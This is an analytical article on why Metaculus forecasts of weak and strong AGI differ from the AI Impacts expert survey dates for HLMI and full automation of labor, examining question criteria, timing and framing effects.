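# How question wording affects the gap between Metaculus and AI Impacts forecasts of AGI

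## The forecasts being compared and the size of the gap

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI system that could do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Researchers do not agree on a definition, and there are no past cases to extrapolate from, so anyone who wants a date for its arrival has to rely on forecasts, many of which come from two sources. Metaculus is a public forecasting website where anyone with an account can put probabilities on future events. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which goes to researchers who publish at the field's main venues.

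Metaculus forecasters expect a "weakly general" AI system in 2028 and a "general" one in 2032. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expect machines to outdo people at every task in the 2040s, but to automate every occupation only close to 2100. Some of the gap may arise because the Metaculus crowd is enthusiastic about AI and the experts are cautious. The questions also differ in wording, format and date, and these differences can move an answer by years or even decades.

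### Who answers

Metaculus asks two questions about AGI. The Weak AGI question (number 3479) is when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general AI" system. The Strong AGI question (number 5121) is the same, but for the first "general AI" system. Metaculus settles each question using written resolution criteria, which are more demanding for the Strong AGI question.

Metaculus forecasters are self-selected. Each spreads probability over possible dates and can revise the answer at any time. Metaculus combines the answers into an aggregate forecast, a single probability distribution that gives more weight to recent entries. The Strong AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), had 1,499 forecasters in a copy of the page from 22 February 2025. By late July 2026 it had about 1,900, and the Weak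 AGI question had about 1,800. The question page gives the number of forecasters but not their professions, so the share who work in AI is unknown. Some of them may also have answered the AI Impacts survey.

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people, every author it could reach who had published in the previous year at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method explains that the invitation was deliberately vague. It gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have less reason to opt in or out. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes' work and sent reminders to people who did not reply. In total, 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. For comparison, AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which invitation lists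 of this length tended to produce a rate of about 10%.

AI Impacts assigns most of its survey questions at random to a fraction of the sample, so no respondent sees the whole questionnaire. Two of these questions ask about human-level performance. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,714 people gave usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL in the 2023 round. Because the questions were assigned at random, a large difference between the two results is unlikely to be due to one group happening to be more optimistic than the other.

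The latest round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts again invited authors from the six venues, sending 19,874 invitations and receiving 2,052 responses (10%). After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained for the analysis.

Two known biases in the survey's sample both seem likely to make its dates later than those of AI researchers in general. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond in 2023, and Grace and colleagues found that this group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the companies that build the most advanced models are probably underrepresented too, because these companies publish less and less at the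 venues from which the survey draws its names. If those researchers expect faster progress than their academic colleagues (plausible, though the survey does not establish it), including more of them would have given an earlier date. Neither bias looks big enough to remove a gap of ten years, let alone seventy. AI Impacts also found little sign that people with a strong interest in the social effects of advanced AI had skewed the results, but it checked the answers on human extinction, not the dates.

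### What a median year is

A forecast of this kind is a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. The median year is where the curve reaches 50%. In the February 2025 copy, the aggregate forecast on the Strong AGI question reached 25% in October 2026, 50% in April 2030 (the median) and 75% in April 2038, leaving a 25% chance of a longer wait. It gave a 1.7% probability to dates after 2199.

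AI Impacts' medians come from a similar curve, which the survey team builds by fitting a distribution to each person's answers and averaging across people. In 2023 that curve gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. So "researchers expect HLMI in 2047" summarizes a very spread-out forecast, and two curves with medians ten years apart can overlap a good deal.

### Three reasons why two forecasts differ

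Suppose builders are renovating a family's house, and two neighbours, Anna and Ben, guess when the work will end.

A definitional difference is a gap between two forecasts that exists because the questions describe different events. For example, if Anna predicts when a family can move back into their house after a renovation, and Ben predicts when the last cupboard door will be on, Anna could say May and Ben August without disagreeing.

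Now suppose both questions are about moving back in. Anna is asked, "By what date is it as likely as not that they will be back?" and says the middle of May. Ben is asked, "How likely is it that they will be back by the end of May?" and says 30%, which implies a later date than Anna's. If they had been asked each other's questions, each might have given the other's answer. A framing effect is a gap between answers to questions that describe the same or nearly the same event.

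Genuine disagreement is the gap that would remain if both neighbours answered the same question in the same format on the same day. There might be such a gap because Ben has hired these builders before and knows they are slow.

It can be hard to tell a definitional difference from a framing effect, as with HLMI and FAOL. The gap of more than half a century between their forecasts is a framing effect if "every task" and "every occupation" describe the same event, and a definitional difference if they describe two. Whether they describe one event or two is open to argument.

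### The headline dates

The Metaculus figures below come from the site's list of AGI questions, in a copy dated 26 July 2026. The survey figures are those Portfolio gives for the latest round.

| Source | Question | When people answered | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weak AGI question | up to July 2026 | 2028 (August) |
| Metaculus | Strong AGI question | up to July 2026 | 2032 (October) |
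| AI Impacts | HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | FAOL | December 2024 | 2098 |

Both survey medians come from a single press report, in Portfolio. The report also lists HLMI medians for the earlier rounds: 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. All three match what AI Impacts published, though the group later recalculated the 2022 figure as 2060. A second outlet, SMARTmania, confirms in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that the fieldwork took place in December 2024 and that about a tenth of the people invited responded, but it gives no dates for HLMI or FAOL. The two medians seem reliable, though less certain than if they came directly from the paper.

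The size of the gap depends on which questions are compared. The forecast for HLMI (2042) is 10 years later than the one for Strong AGI (2032) and 14 years later than the one for Weak AGI (2028). The forecast for FAOL (2098) is 66 years later than the one for Strong AGI and 70 years later than the one for Weak AGI. These differences are calculated from the table and appear in neither source. A writer could accurately quote the 10-year gap to argue that the crowd and the experts roughly agree, or the 70-year gap to argue that they disagree widely.

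Fourteen of the seventy years separate the Weak AGI question from HLMI, where the forecasters, the event and the date all differ. The other fifty-six separate HLMI from FAOL, two questions in a single survey that randomly assigned AI researchers to one or the other. A difference between Metaculus forecasters and AI researchers therefore cannot explain the larger part of the gap.

### Why the readings must share a date

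The table's two halves are 19 months apart, so part of the gap may reflect changes in opinion over that time. Portfolio notes that the survey data were already more than 18 months old when they came out, and opinion can shift quickly. The HLMI median moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which is more than the distance between the Strong AGI question and HLMI. It moved another five years earlier between 2023 and 2024. Nobody has measured the change between December 2024 and July 2026, but if the median moved five more years earlier, the true gap in July 2026 would be five years rather than ten.

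The December 2024 survey should therefore be compared with Metaculus values from the same month. Archived web pages can show numbers that were already out of date when the page was stored. One copy of the Strong AGI question, archived in November 2025, gives a median of 29 November 2031 but counts only 1,421 forecasters, fewer than the 1,499 in the February 2025 copy. The total should only grow over time, so the 2031 median is almost certainly older than the one in the February copy.

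The forecaster counts also give a rough date for the 2031 reading. The question gained about 400 forecasters in the 17 months between February 2025 and July 2026, or about 24 a month. The 2031 reading had 78 fewer forecasters than the February 2025 reading. At that pace, the difference amounts to a little over three months (78 ÷ 24 ≈ 3.3), which puts the 2031 reading in November 2024. People do not join at a steady rate, so the estimate could be off by some months. Still, it suggests that the survey's fieldwork fell between the two readings, or close to the earlier one, and that the Strong AGI median in December 2024 was 2030 or 2031.

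With matched dates, the gap between the Strong AGI question and HLMI is 11 or 12 years (2042 − 2031 and 2042 − 2030), slightly more than the ten years in the headline table. The table's gap is smaller partly because Metaculus forecasters have since moved their median later, from April 2030 in the February 2025 copy to October 2032 in July 2026. The matched gap between the Strong AGI question and FAOL is 67 or 68 years.

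We have no December 2024 reading of the Weak AGI question to compare with the survey, but we can estimate its range. Its median should not have been later than that of the Strong AGI question, which has stricter criteria, and could hardly have been earlier than 2025. That puts the gap at 11 to 17 years for HLMI and 67 to 73 years for FAOL, so correcting for the date changes the seventy-year figure by at most three years.

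The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) dates the fieldwork for the 2023 round to October 2023, so the results should be compared with Metaculus medians from that month. Judging by the forecaster counts, neither of the older copies of the Strong AGI question goes back that far, which leaves the 2023 results (2047 for HLMI, 2116 for FAOL) without a matched value. Comparing them with the Metaculus medians of July 2026 would be a mistake, because part of the resulting 15-year gap between the Strong AGI question and HLMI (2047 − 2032) would only reflect researchers having changed their minds between October 2023 and December 2024.

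## What it takes to resolve the two Metaculus questions

Each Metaculus question defines AGI by four tests, and forecasters predict when a single AI system will have publicly passed all four. Whether the medians of 2028 and 2032 can be compared with the survey's dates depends on how difficult the tests are.

### The Weak AGI question

The Weak AGI question opened on 18 January 2020 as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and is now titled Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its author, whom the site lists only as Anthony (2020), mentioned two surveys about the arrival of general AI, one of which asked AI researchers about HLMI, and asked forecasters to narrow the wide range of dates. He seems to have meant the question as a more precise version of what the surveys ask. Because AGI is hard to define, he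 tied it to existing benchmarks, and he conceded that this set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a separate Metaculus question about a demanding Turing test. The newer title makes the lower bar clearer, but the tests have barely changed, so forecasts from 2020 and today are about nearly the same event.

A "typical college-educated human" should find all four tests easy. One is to "reliably" pass a Turing test as hard as the one for the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a Turing test contest last held in 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a May 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the finals, which had four judges, four chatbots and four humans. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one chatbot and one human for 25 minutes. A chatbot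 that fooled half the judges won silver.

This measures how well a system imitates a person under questioning, which is not quite the same as how capable it is. Steve Worswick, who built the chatbot that won bronze in 2018, pointed out that a machine that gives the exact population of Norway does not seem human. After the first contest, Shieber argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993) that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

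The word "reliably" is also hard to apply. Suppose a chatbot is so good that the judges can only guess. Four judges can guess in 16 equally likely ways. In one of these the chatbot fools nobody, in four it fools exactly one judge, and in the other 11 it fools at least two, which is enough for silver. By this calculation, a perfect imitation of a person would miss silver 31% of the time (5 ÷ 16). The LessWrong post makes the same point without the arithmetic, and its author did not know how the organizers allowed for it.

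Another test is to score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "the vase would not fit in the box because it was too small", "it" is the box. The question text gives WinoGrande, a large set of such sentences, as an example of a robust version, but any comparable set on which people score at least 90% also counts. The test only covers common sense within single sentences.

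The mathematics test uses the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The system has to reach the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an exam from about 2015 to 2020, given only images of the pages. The older text also required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Metaculus has since dropped that limit, which made the test easier to pass. It also made the test much easier to check, because a developer that trains on a large part of the internet could hardly prove that it had stayed under the limit.

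The last test is to learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, from the screen image and the standard controls, and to explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The time limit makes this difficult, because software can play much faster than a person and could otherwise find the rooms by repetition over years of game time. This is the only one of the four tests that measures how fast a system learns something new.

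A "single unified software system" has to do all of this. According to the question text, it should be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays a video game. This requirement is meant to rule out four specialized programs combined just for the test.

The criteria set no limit on cost, so a system that used a million dollars of computing power to pass would count. They include no physical work or actual job, and only the Turing test covers reliability, so a system could meet every criterion without being able to replace a worker.

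### The claim that only the video game is left

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick claimed on 14 February that AI had already met three of the four criteria. He credited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that he returned to the claim on 10 March, citing a post by Stefan Schubert. Blockchain.News cautions that these are discussion points that nobody has independently verified.

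The case that AI can meet the requirements is strongest for the SAT. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored well above the 75th percentile in mathematics, and current models read images well enough that scanned pages should not be much of an obstacle.

GPT-3, the system Mollick names, is a poor example for the Winograd test. It scored about 78% on WinoGrande in OpenAI's 2020 tests and came close to 90% only on the original, smaller set of sentences, which the word "robust" seems meant to exclude. Later models have done much better, so one of them has probably met the criterion.

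People disagree most about the Turing test. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes the 2025 study behind the claim that GPT-4.5 passed. Participants chatted with both the model and another person for five minutes, then said which they thought was human, and 73% of the time they picked GPT-4.5. A Loebner judge had 25 minutes. Metaculus administrators also infer, from transcripts of past contests in which judges asked the chatbots Winograd questions, that the test has to be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges. The study did not use expert judges.

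The LessWrong post calls this the hardest of the four criteria, because a judge who finds one weak point can keep pressing on it. It reports that in 2023 an unpractised judge typically needed only two minutes to tell a chatbot from a person. The GPT-4.5 study suggests that finding is out of date for ordinary judges, but does not show how an expert would do in 25 minutes. An expert could, for example, ask for something that commercial models refuse to write and see which of the two participants declines. A developer could remove those refusals for a test, but would need a reason to do so.

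Mollick's list also names three different models, but the question requires a single one. GPT-4.5 or any newer model could very likely pass both the Winograd and SAT tests, so this requirement matters more for the game, which must be played by the same system that chats. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, one trader bet no on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, giving *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified system" requirement as the reasons.

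Nobody appears to have publicly shown a general-purpose system that explores all 24 rooms within the time limit, and the question was still open in late July 2026. On a fair reading, AI systems have met two of the four criteria, Winograd and the SAT. They may be able to pass the Turing test but have not yet done so in the required form, and the game criterion remains unmet.

### The Strong AGI question

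The Strong AGI question began as a tougher version of the Weak AGI question. The web address of one older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* contains the words "stronger operationalization". Manifold's betting market of the same name copies the question's criteria in full. Like the Weak AGI criteria, these require a single unified system, but the tasks need only be "completable by at least some humans", rather than easy for a typical graduate.

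The Turing test lasts two hours and is adversarial. Judges should ask difficult questions that favour the human participants, and both sides can send text, images and audio. Nobody appears to have run such a test successfully. A copy of Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) lists a related Metaculus question about a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test", with a median forecast of May 2029. That is earlier than any recent median for the Strong AGI question, so forecasters as a group seem to expect some other criterion to take longer.

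The most likely candidate is the robotics task. Given suitable hardware and instructions written for people, the system has to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. The question text links to assembly guides from De Agostini, a publisher that sells such kits. This is the only physical task in either question, and it combines reading instructions, planning many steps and handling small parts. It leaves out nearly all other manual work, such as nursing and plumbing. No one seems to have shown a robot building the car or anything comparable.

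The question tests knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers 57 subjects from law to physics. The older text required at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. A copy from 15 March 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, requires only the 90% average, so a system that is hopeless at one subject can now pass. The leading models have averaged over 90% since 2024, so this criterion is met. It measures exam knowledge, which is far from the ability to practise law or physics.

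For coding, the system must solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, another benchmark Hendrycks helped create. Only its first answer to each problem counts. The problems are short, self-contained exercises, so they don't test the ability to maintain large programs, which is much of what software engineers do. Developers now tend to report newer coding tests, and none appears to have published an APPS score of 90%. Given how much AI coding has improved, this is probably mainly because labs choose to run other tests, rather than because their models couldn't reach that score.

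A single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the car. A robot that built the car once and failed the next nine times would meet the criterion as written, even though it would be too unreliable to use for paid work.

Several people have argued that these criteria are too weak to define AGI. In a March 2023 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, David Mathers wrote that the Metaculus definitions do not require anything "inherently transformative", such as the ability to automate all labour. A LessWrong analysis, as summarized by Longterm Wiki, argues that a system could pass every benchmark and still not act independently enough to replace human workers. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might count. The market's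 76% probability that the question is too weak is poor evidence, because only a handful of people traded and the market's creator will settle it by personal judgement.

Still, the objection seems right for the comparison with the survey. Passing an exam, a coding test and a long conversation test, and building one model car, is a much smaller achievement than doing every task better and more cheaply than people. So someone who agreed with the surveyed researchers about everything could still give an earlier date for the Strong AGI question than for HLMI.

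### A public announcement, not a capability

Both questions are about when someone will announce an AI system that passes the tests, not when a system will be able to pass them. A developer or researcher can demonstrate the system, or its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria. On the Weak AGI question, if people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. On the Strong AGI question, such a committee can vote to resolve the question even without a demonstration or statement, and Metaculus administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed.

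The questions resolve to the day the system and its capabilities first become public, for instance in a talk, paper or press release. If the committee took six months to accept a result, the question would still resolve to the day of the original report. But if a capable system exists and nobody tests it or vouches for it, the question stays open.

This could easily happen. In *Is weakly general AI already possible?*, an online discussion from the GPT-4 period, one participant argued that if OpenAI could already build a weakly general system, the main uncertainty was when OpenAI or a similar company would find it worthwhile. Others replied that the Turing test was harder than this assumed. One noted that GPT-4 was bad at most board games, which a judge could use to test it by text. Both sides have a point, but the argument about incentives has grown stronger as models have improved. A company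 gains little from getting its best model to play Montezuma's Revenge, a forty-year-old video game, and the Loebner Prize, the contest that used to test chatbots, no longer exists.

A forecasting question that depends on a particular event can end without a clear answer. In September 2021, Metaculus asked when the Loebner Prize would award a silver medal. About a month later it resolved the question as "ambiguous", perhaps because the prize had ended. The Weak AGI question avoids depending on the prize itself by asking for a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but someone still has to organize such a test.

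The market in Manifold's *AGI When?* asks about capability directly. It resolves to the year in which a system "exists which is capable of passing" a high-quality Turing test. The AI Impacts definitions are closer to that wording, since HLMI is about what machines can do and FAOL is about what people could build. Requiring an announcement can only make the Metaculus dates later. If Metaculus asked about capability instead, its medians would probably be earlier and the gap to the survey slightly larger.

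### Why the Weak AGI median moved later

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median Weak AGI forecast of January 2026, compared with October 2042 about a year before and 2050 in early 2020. At one point the median was as early as October 2025. Since the summer of 2025 it has mostly moved later, even as AI systems kept improving. The table gives the medians from dated copies of the Metaculus pages, with a dash where a copy does not show one of the two medians.

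| Date of copy | Weak AGI median | Strong AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | – |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Between the end of August 2025 and late July 2026, the median moved about 16 months later while 11 months passed. A median can move later simply because time passes and nothing happens, so this shift doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI. Someone who thinks a parcel will probably come this morning has to move their best guess to the afternoon if it hasn't come by noon, even without any news from the post office.

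We can estimate the size of this effect from the August 2025 copy, which put 25% of the probability before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. We assume that the probability is spread evenly between these dates. By late July 2026, about 6.5 of the 15 months between the first two dates had passed, which adds 11 percentage points (6.5 ÷ 15 × 25) to the first 25%. So 36% of the original probability was in the past, and 64% remained. The new median is the date that splits this 64% in half, which is when the original forecast reaches 68% (36 + 32). Going from 50% to 68% takes 18 of the 25 points between April 2027 and June 2030, or about 27 of the 37.5 months (18 ÷ 25 × 37.5), so the new median is July 2029.

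On this rough calculation, forecasters who had learned only that nobody had announced a qualifying system should have moved their median to around the middle of 2029. They moved it to August 2028. The passage of time can therefore explain more than the whole shift, and the year's other news, taken together, seems to have made them expect a qualifying system somewhat sooner. A curve with more probability on early dates would give a date a few months earlier, but still in 2029. The calculation is less reliable if many people left old forecasts unchanged, because those forecasts would still include probability on dates that had already passed.

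The Strong AGI median supports this reading, at least for the later part of the period. Between October 2025 and July 2026, it moved eight months earlier, while the Weak AGI median moved ten months later. If forecasters had lost confidence in AI, both should have moved later. The passage of time has little effect on the Strong AGI median, because forecasters put less than a quarter of the probability before October 2028. Between February and October 2025, however, the Strong AGI median moved from April 2030 to June 2033, so growing caution about AI in general may explain part of the Weak AGI median's move six months later between August and October 2025.

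Testing delay helps explain why the question did not resolve. In July 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance of resolution within a little over five months, and in June 2026 they again gave a 25% chance of resolution within about five months. They might do this because many of them think a suitable system is almost ready and are waiting for someone to run the tests, or because they keep underestimating how hard the game or the Turing test is. To find out which, someone would have to give a leading model 100 hours of *Montezuma's Revenge*. If it failed, that would show the delay was due to a lack of capability rather than a lack of testing.

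Two other explanations seem weaker. New forecasters may have brought later dates, but few joined. Metaculus showed 1,674 forecasters on the question in August 2025 and about 1,700 in June 2026. Recent entries count for more, so newcomers have a disproportionate influence, but probably not enough to move the median by 16 months. The criteria might also have become stricter, but the only known change to the text loosened them by removing the limit on SAT exams.

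### Whether forecasters answer the written question

All of this assumes that forecasters have read the criteria. Some may see "general AI" in the title and answer based on their own definition of it. Nobody has measured how many do, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

The Weak AGI median has moved later, which suggests that many forecasters do read the question's text. A year of better AI systems should have brought the date closer for anyone who answers from a general impression. A later date makes sense only if forecasters are thinking about conditions that nobody has yet met, such as the one involving an Atari game. Metaculus also scores its users against the written criteria, so regular forecasters have a reason to check how a question differs from its title. The trader who bet against weak AGI in 2025 had clearly checked this.

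However, some Metaculus forecasts are inconsistent with each other. Anthony's question page shows that in October 2025, forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 32.8 months after the first weak AGI. Added to the Weak AGI median of October 2027, that puts superintelligence in July 2030, almost three years before the Strong AGI median of June 2033. It is hard to see why a superintelligent system would need three more years to pass an exam and assemble a model car. The comparison is not exact, because medians do not simply add up and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question. A comment under *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?* discusses an earlier version of the problem, in which the two AGI questions were 11 years apart and superintelligence came about ten months after the first AGI. The commenter called this an inconsistency that others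 had pointed out at least twice before. The simplest explanation is that people who answer the superintelligence question imagine something much more capable than a system that passes the four weak tests.

Metaculus lets users vote on "key factors" that could change a forecast. On the Strong AGI question, the two with the most votes in March 2026 were a Chinese war with Taiwan (84) and strong regulation of AI companies by the US government (52), according to Longterm Wiki. The factors shown do not include robot assembly or the difficulty of a two-hour Turing test. War and regulation would also delay AI meeting the written criteria, by slowing its progress. Not everyone takes the votes seriously, since 22 on the Weak AGI question went to an AI becoming a student at an art university in Vienna. Still, the factors seem to be more about AI progress in general than about the four tests.

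People who report the forecasts often misstate the criteria. The Decoder wrote that weak AGI should be able to do "all the tasks that a typical college graduate can easily perform". The question requires only four tasks, which such a graduate could easily do. Mollick's summary, as Blockchain.News reports it, gives the SAT requirement as a score of 75% instead of the 75th percentile. These mistakes don't show how forecasters read the question, but a newcomer who finds it through such an article may start with the wrong event in mind.

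If most Metaculus forecasters answer the question as written, much of the gap between the Metaculus medians and the survey's HLMI forecasts comes from the different definitions, because the Metaculus tests are so much easier than "every task". If most of them answer with their own idea of AGI, they are forecasting something closer to HLMI, and more of the gap has to come from framing effects or genuine disagreement. Survey respondents may also have answered with their own idea of "every task" or "every occupation".

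## What the AI Impacts survey asks: every task or every occupation

Instead of AGI, AI Impacts asks researchers about either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, or full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. Both definitions are much harder to meet than the Metaculus tests, and as written they describe nearly the same event. Yet in all four rounds of the survey, the median forecast for FAOL was more than fifty years later than the one for HLMI.

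### The definitions, clause by clause

Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey defines HLMI as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when machines meet the same standard in every occupation. Under both definitions, respondents should ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself and "think feasibility, not adoption".

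HLMI is so demanding because it requires machines to outperform people at "every task". If people remain better at even one, HLMI has not arrived, so its date depends on the task that takes machines longest. The "every occupation" wording is just as strict, because its date depends on the last occupation to become automatable.

"Better and more cheaply" adds two conditions. The definition does not specify whether machines have to beat an average worker or the best one, and a respondent who thinks of the best surgeons will probably give a later date. The price condition, which the Metaculus criteria lack, ties the date to wages, since a cleaning robot could be cheaper than a cleaner in Zurich but more expensive than one in Dhaka.

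"Unaided" excludes machines that need a person's help, such as a program that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct. But HLMI is looser than the Metaculus questions in one respect, because "machines" is plural. Thousands of machines, each good at one task, would together count as HLMI, while Metaculus requires a single unified system.

The survey gives serving on a jury as an example of work in which being human is an advantage in itself. Other cases are less clear. Some respondents may leave out teaching because they feel that small children need a human teacher, however well a machine explains things, while others may include it. The more work respondents leave out, the earlier their forecast dates should be.

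"Feasibility, not adoption" means that machines only have to be capable of the work, even if nobody adopts them. This makes HLMI and FAOL easier to reach. AI Impacts explained the idea more fully for the survey's narrower tasks, where "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in less than a year if it chose to.

### Work that would delay HLMI but not Strong AGI

A system would resolve the Strong AGI question by passing the exam, the coding test and the two-hour Turing test, and by building the model car. Even then, several ordinary kinds of work could still keep HLMI years away.

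The survey's list of narrower tasks includes installing the electrical wiring in a new house. The model car in the Metaculus question comes as a kit with step-by-step instructions, and the robot can build it on a table. An electrician has to pull cables through walls, work around the plumber's pipes and deal with a building that doesn't quite match the plan. In 2023, respondents thought it would take 17 years for machines to have an even chance of wiring a house.

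The condition on price means that machines must do every task more cheaply than people. If a robot can make hotel beds and scrub bathtubs perfectly well but costs more per room than a human cleaner, HLMI has not arrived.

A third example is maintaining a large piece of software for several years, which the Strong AGI coding test leaves out. All three examples would also delay FAOL, because electrician, hotel cleaner and software engineer are occupations.

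It is much harder to think of something that would delay Strong AGI but not HLMI. One possibility is that nobody organizes the tests. Another is that the machines are all specialized, but if machines could do every task better than people, they could also build a single system that passes the Metaculus tests. So apart from a delay in testing, a consistent forecaster should expect Strong AGI no later than HLMI.

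### What the random assignment shows

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so each group's answers show roughly what the other group would have said if asked the same question. Both groups were large in 2023, so chance is not a plausible explanation for that year's 69-year gap.

This establishes that the questions caused the gap, but not which part of them did, because the two groups saw different instructions and different preceding questions as well as different definitions.

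The gap has appeared in every round. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the rounds are comparable. The latest results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 dates in the table come from Portfolio, whose short descriptions of the two questions fit the earlier wording.

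| Round | HLMI median | FAOL median | Gap in years | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

Some people quote the 2016 forecast for FAOL as 2136 instead of 2138. Both dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that round, which puts FAOL 122 years away in the main text and rounds this to 120 in the abstract.

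The last column is our own calculation. In 2024, for example, respondents expected to wait 74 years for FAOL (2098 − 2024) and 18 years for HLMI (2042 − 2024), and 74 ÷ 18 is about 4.1. That ratio is slightly higher than in 2022 and much higher than in 2016, so researchers don't seem to have begun to read the two questions more alike. The gap in years has nearly halved since 2022 because both waits have become shorter.

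The ratio is similar at the early end of the 2023 forecasts, which gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. Those dates are 4 and 14 years after the survey, a ratio of 3.5. The question's wording therefore seems to scale the entire forecast by a similar factor, so the difference in years is small for early dates and very large for late ones.

### Possible causes of the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. According to Portfolio, the survey team still considers the cause unclear after the 2024 round, though differences in definition and framing may contribute.

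Only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents to the FAOL question can allow for a war or other catastrophe that holds back research, which would make their dates later. But this could explain the whole gap only if they considered such a catastrophe very likely.

In the 2023 results, the FAOL forecast reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. If the probability rose evenly between those years, it was about 15% in 2047 (10 + 40 × 10 ÷ 79), when the HLMI forecast reached 50%. If both groups had the same event in mind, disruption would have to prevent it in roughly 70% of the cases in which it would otherwise have happened by 2047 (1 − 15 ÷ 50).

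Few researchers seem to be that pessimistic. Portfolio reports that in 2023 the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. A disruption to science should be more likely, since it could be much milder and have many other causes, but 70% within 24 years would be an extraordinary forecast. With a 10% chance of disruption, the median would move to the year in which the forecast without disruption reaches 56% (50 ÷ 0.9), probably less than ten years later. The assumption therefore explains at most a small part of the gap. AI Impacts could check this by adding the same sentence to the FAOL question.

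Alternatively, "occupation" may make people think of physical work, while "task" does not. Respondents who get the HLMI question would then be predicting when machines will be able to do mental work, and those who get the FAOL question would also be predicting when robots will be able to do physical work. If so, people who name an occupation that will be among the last to become automatable should mostly choose manual ones.

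Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asks respondents to name an occupation they think will be among the last to be fully automated. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into the categories of O\*NET, a US database of occupations. The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technical healthcare staff (56), management (49), and a category that combines arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Construction, repair and cleaning are not among the top five. Some of the work in these five categories is physical, such as surgery or laboratory work, but the limits of robots don't explain why someone would expect mathematicians to be among the last replaced.

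The list is good evidence of what the respondents were thinking about, and it counts against the physical-work explanation. It is a poor guide to which jobs will be automated last, because the respondents are computer scientists, who know how hard their own work is and may underestimate how hard it is to fit a kitchen. AI Impacts had also just asked them about AI researchers as an occupation, which may have made them think of their own field.

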